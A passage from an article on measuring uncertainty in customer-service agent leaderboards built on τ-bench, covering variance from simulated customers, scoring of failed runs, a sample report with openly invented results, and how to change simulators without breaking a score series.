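| Tasks | σ_t²/T | More tasks | Partly cancels, because both get the same tasks |
| Simulator's generosity | σ_u²/J | More simulators | Cancels |
| Agent–simulator interaction | σ²/J | More simulators | Counts twice |
| Runs | s²/(J × R) | More runs, with any simulator | Counts twice |

The task term applies only to claims about tasks outside the benchmark, so a leaderboard that ranks agents on one fixed set of tasks can leave it out. For an agent that passes about 70% of 115 retail tasks, the single-run formula gives a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/115), or 4.3 points, which covers tasks and runs together. If the noise between runs is 2.7 points, as in Seshadri and colleagues' experiment, the tasks account for √(4.3² − 2.7²), or about 3.3 points.

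Jain and Sandhu's experiment gives a rough size for the simulator terms. Their GPT-5.5 agent's means with the seven simulators have a standard deviation of 5.3 points. (The 4.9 points given earlier described only those seven. Estimating the spread among all the simulators they might have picked requires dividing the sum of squared deviations by six instead of seven.) Averaging over three independently chosen simulators would reduce the standard deviation to 5.3/√3, or about 3.0 points.

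Extra runs with one simulator would reduce the uncertainty much less. The 5.3 points include some noise because Jain and Sandhu ran each task only once per simulator. By the single-run formula, that noise is at most 2.2 points. The simulators therefore account for at least √(5.3² − 2.2²), or about 4.8 points, which extra runs with a single simulator would not reduce.

The figure also depends on the mix of tasks. The standard deviation across the seven simulators is 10.5 points for retail and 1.6 for banking. A retail-only leaderboard would still have an uncertainty of about 6 points after averaging over three simulators.

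### Scores and gaps between scores

With only one agent, Jain and Sandhu's results can't show how much of the 4.8 points is generosity and how much is interaction. To estimate σ from a table with several agents and several simulators, compute for each cell

leftover = cell − agent's mean − simulator's mean + overall mean.

With I agents and J simulators, the estimate is then

σ² = (sum of squared leftovers)/((I − 1)(J − 1)) − s²/R.

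The square root of the first part of this formula is 3.3 points for the means in the HyperCLOVA X table and 1.1 points for the four agents and three simulators in the TurnFlow table. Both figures are slightly too high because they include noise between runs, and both come from so few cells that the true values could be quite different. Still, they suggest trying σ = 1 and σ = 3.

The next table compares ways to allocate 12 runs per agent. It gives standard errors in points for a fixed set of tasks, with noise of 2.2 points between runs and a total simulator spread of 4.8 points.

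| Design and claim | One agent's score | Gap, if σ = 1 | Gap, if σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator, claim about that simulator only | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| One simulator, claim about simulators in general | 4.8 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| Three simulators with 4 runs each, general claim | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Twelve simulators with 1 run each, general claim | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

If the interaction is small, one simulator is enough to compare two agents fairly well, even though neither score is reliable as an absolute number. If σ is 3 points, the gap between the agents is almost as uncertain as either score, because each agent's score includes its own interaction term.

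These calculations treat the simulators as independent draws from a wider group, but simulators in real panels are not fully independent. Three versions of one developer's model probably behave similarly. If their effects on the score have a correlation of 0.5, averaging them reduces the 5.3 points to 4.3, compared with 3.0 for independent simulators.

Screening simulators for fidelity may reduce the spread between them. The standard deviation of the agent's means falls to 3.6 points among the five of Jain and Sandhu's simulators with a User Fidelity Score of at least 0.75. Much of the drop comes from excluding GPT-5.4-mini, so this is only a hint that faithful simulators agree more closely. It is still a reason to describe the wider group precisely, for example as "simulators that pass our screening" instead of "language models".

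A small panel also gives a poor estimate of how much scores vary between simulators. With three simulators, a 95% confidence interval based only on their scores extends 4.3 standard errors in each direction, not the usual 2. If the standard error is 3.0 points, that is ±13 points. With all seven of Jain and Sandhu's simulators, the agent's mean is 74.0% and the interval runs from about 69% to 79%. An operator with two or three simulators should publish each score separately, since the interval around the average will be too wide to be much use.

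### Which claim the score supports

Whether a score needs the simulator terms depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. A developer checking whether this week's agent is better than last week's can keep one simulator and treat it as part of the test. So can someone rerunning a published entry to see if it reproduces. In both cases the score is conditional on a named simulator, and only the noise between runs matters. A leaderboard can also rank agents this way if it names the simulator next to the ranking.

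A company choosing an agent usually wants to know how it performs beyond conversations with Gemma-31B as the customer. Comparing entries from two leaderboards, or claiming that an agent is the best at customer service, also depends on the result holding with other simulators. For these purposes, the right measure is an average over simulators, and its standard error has to include the terms that only adding simulators can reduce.

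An operator who has run only one simulator can still warn readers about the uncertainty that choice adds. If an agent scores 78% with a standard error of 1 point between runs, the operator can report that margin for the named simulator and add that a different one could move the score by 10 points. That figure is about twice the 4.8 points from Jain and Sandhu's experiment. It comes from one agent and one mix of tasks, but it gives a better idea of the uncertainty than the 1 point alone.

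### Counting runs that fail

Two operators can publish different scores from the same conversations if they handle broken runs differently. The original τ-bench code counts an empty reply, or a tool call that isn't valid JSON (the format tools expect), as an infrastructure fault. It retries up to three times and, if the fault persists, leaves the trial out of the average.

This is reasonable when a server has crashed. But some agents produce empty replies because they are weak, and their worst trials are then left out of their score. Yano and colleagues found this with the small model Qwen3.5-4B. The table shows its success rates on the English tasks. The third column is calculated here from the published counts.

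| Domain | τ-bench's rule (%) | Same trials, empty replies counted as failures (%) | Yano and colleagues' rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 93.3 | 46.7 | 28.7 |
| Retail | 85.3 | 71.3 | 50.9 |
| Telecom | 98.7 | 87.7 | 52.0 |

In the airline domain, half of the model's 150 trials ended in empty replies. It passed 70 of the other 75 and so scored 93.3%, the best of 11 agents. With Yano and colleagues' rule it came last. The last column is lower than the third, probably because the original rule also lets retries rescue trials that had gone wrong. Some of the difference may be noise, since Yano and colleagues seem to have run the trials again. (gpt-oss-120b scored higher on retail under the stricter rule, which rescoring the same trials couldn't produce.)

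In J-tau, their Japanese version, Yano and colleagues count a trial as a failure if the agent produced the empty reply or malformed call, and discard it if the simulator did. This rule is sensible because an agent shouldn't lose points for the simulator's errors. But discarding trials can still distort the score if simulators make more errors in long conversations. Those conversations probably involve harder tasks, so the remaining trials would be easier than the full set.

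It's better to rerun a discarded trial with the same task until the simulator completes it. This also keeps the number of trials per task equal, which pass^k needs. If some trials can't be completed, the operator can show how much they could change the score. Suppose an agent passes 260 of 342 trials and the simulator crashes in 10 of the others. Leaving those 10 out gives a pass rate of 78.3%. Counting them all as failures gives 76.0%, and counting them all as passes gives 78.9%.

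Even one missing trial can create a false difference. In Jain and Sandhu's banking results, the agent scored 45.8% with Sonnet-4-6 and 45.4% with Gemini-3.5-Flash. It passed 44 tasks with each, but an infrastructure error had removed one task from the Sonnet-4-6 run, so those passes were out of 96 instead of 97. Readers can work this out because Jain and Sandhu mark the affected results.

The case is different when the simulator ends a conversation too early, because the conversation did take place. Discarding the failures that a judge blames on the simulator removes trials where the simulator hurt the agent but keeps those where it helped. In Yano and colleagues' retail trials, discarding the 36 failures blamed on the simulator would raise the GLM-5.2 agent's score from 81.6% to 91.2%, whereas improving the simulator with the English guideline raised it only to 89.2%. For four of their five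 agents, discarding blamed failures gives a higher score than improving the simulator did.

The safest course is to leave these conversations in the score and publish how often the simulator makes serious errors. The operator should measure that rate on a random sample of all conversations, including those the agent passed.

### A report, filled in

Here is an example of a complete entry. The models playing the customer are real, but the agents and results are invented.

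| Item | Entry for Agent A |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | τ²-bench v1.0.0, commit 8ebb749, no local changes; retail, all 114 tasks |
| Agent | Version of 1 September 2026; benchmark's standard agent prompt; default temperature; high reasoning effort |
| Simulator | Gemma-4-31B-it, original 16-bit weights, with links to the exact revision and serving software; temperature 1.0; thinking off |
| Simulator's prompt | Benchmark's English guideline, unchanged, with a link to the file |
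| Runs | 4 per task, 456 conversations, 7–11 September 2026; caching of model replies off |
| Scoring | Database check, plus a named judge model for any condition that code can't check |
| Simulator errors | Serious errors in 22 of 200 randomly chosen conversations (11%); labelled by a named judge, with 50 labels checked by a person |
| Failed runs | 3 simulator crashes, rerun; 5 empty replies from the agent, counted as failures |
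| Family and training | Agent unrelated to either simulator; its developer states that neither was used in training |
| Second simulator | GLM-5.2-FP8 (8-bit weights), same prompt and number of runs |

The commit number identifies one exact state of the benchmark's code. Jain and Sandhu publish theirs and note the two changes they made to the code. The numerical precision matters because the 8-bit and 16-bit versions of a model can behave slightly differently. The operator should record the reasoning setting that reached the model, since software can fail to pass it on, as happened with Sonnet-4-6 in Jain and Sandhu's experiment.

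The τ²-bench code can store a model's replies and reuse them, although it doesn't do so by default. With this caching on, repeated runs could share some replies, which would make the variation between runs look smaller than it is.

Reports need to name the judge model, even for a benchmark known for checking databases. Yano and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to score part of the retail domain because some of its tasks have conditions about the conversation itself.

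The ranking then shows results with both simulators. Each ± is the standard error over four runs with the given simulator, assuming the same 2.7 points of noise between runs as before.

| Place | Agent | Gemma-31B as customer (%) | GLM-5.2 as customer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Agent A | 78.3 ± 1.4 | 83.6 ± 1.4 |
| 1–2 | Agent B | 76.1 ± 1.4 | 84.9 ± 1.4 |
| 3 | Agent C† | 70.4 ± 1.4 | 75.9 ± 1.4 |

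† Same model family as Gemma-31B.

The standard error of a lead here is about 1.9 points. Agent A leads B by 2.2 points with one simulated customer and trails by 1.3 with the other. Both gaps are under two standard errors, so the operator lists the two agents as tied. Agent C trails both by at least 5.7 points with either customer, so its third place is secure for these two simulators. The dagger is a reminder to check whether C did unusually well with the simulator related to it. C gained 5.5 points when an unrelated model replaced that simulator, while A gained 5.3 and B gained 8.8, so nothing suggests that it did.

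Leaderboards don't always show ties. Artificial Analysis' telecom page puts JT-35B-Flash first with 99.1%, "followed by" GLM-5.2 with 99.1% and GLM-4.7-Flash with 98.8%. On a test of 114 tasks, one task is worth 0.9 percentage points in a single run. These three agents effectively have the same score, and their order could change with the next run.

Most people will see only the headline number, often copied into another table, so the most important details should be attached to it. "78.3% (τ²-bench retail, Gemma-31B as customer, 4 runs)" is short enough to copy whole. Steel.dev's tracker has a notes column where such a label would fit, and two of its entries already list the simulator there.

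### Changing the simulator without breaking the series

A leaderboard will eventually need a new simulator, and its older scores will then no longer be comparable with its newer ones. A progress chart that continued across the change could show large gains that no agent had made. For example, if a telecom chart switched its simulator from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.1, HyperCLOVA X would appear to gain 27 points, although only the simulated customer had changed.

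The operator can prevent this by running a set of agents with both simulators and publishing both sets of scores side by side. Running only a few agents and adding their average change to the other agents' old scores works only if the change is about the same for every agent.

Yano and colleagues' telecom results show how misleading it can be to compare scores across benchmark versions. In the next version of J-tau, they plan to remove an instruction about JSON from the agent's prompt because it led Kimi-K3 to send customers JSON instead of ordinary sentences. They tested ten agents with and without the instruction. This was a change to the agent's prompt, not the simulator, but the same arithmetic applies to any change of version.

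The ten agents gained 2.6 points on average. Adding that to Kimi-K3's old score of 67.0% would give 69.6%, but the agent scored 84.8% without the instruction. The GLM-5.2 agent lost 0.6 points, and llm-jp-4.1-33b lost 5.8.

If d is the standard deviation of the changes among n agents that have been rerun, the prediction for another agent has a standard error of

d × √(1 + 1/n).

For the ten agents, d is 6.6 points, so the standard error is 6.9 points and a 95% interval extends about 16 points in each direction. Rerunning more agents would give a more precise estimate of the average change, but the standard error of the prediction for a single agent would still be at least d. A converted score is therefore closer to a guess than to a measurement, though it would look like a measurement to readers. An operator should instead rerun every agent that still matters to readers and leave the new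 column blank for the others.

If rerunning every agent is too expensive, the operator should start with the near-equal agents at the top, since a new simulator can most easily reorder them. The operator should also rerun some weak and middling agents, agents related to the old or new simulator, and a few with open weights. Open-weight agents can be run again at the next simulator change, whereas a hosted agent may have been withdrawn by then.

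If the old column is a year old, providers may have changed their hosted agents since then, and the difference between the columns would mix those changes with the effect of the simulator. Repeating a few of the old runs in the same week as the new ones would reveal such changes. If the repeated runs don't reproduce the old scores, the operator needs fresh runs for both columns.

When a leaderboard changes its simulator, it should postpone other changes or at least report them in a separate column. Yano and colleagues repaired about a tenth of the original retail and airline tasks, and repairs like these also change scores. If a leaderboard introduces new tasks and a new simulator together, it needs a third set of runs, with the new tasks and the old simulator, to separate their effects.

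Each change also needs a version number and a dated explanation. Artificial Analysis numbers the versions of its composite index, which was at version 5.0.1 in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A December 2025 entry in the changelog of *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard hosted at Princeton University, says that the operators removed all results for one type of agent because its demonstration file contained examples from the test set. A similar entry could name the old and new simulators, explain the switch and link to the two columns.

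Sometimes the old simulator becomes unavailable before anyone has run the same agents with both simulators. The operator then can't connect the old scores to the new ones. The old table can stay online as an archive labeled with its simulator's name, and the new table has to start from the agents that are still available.
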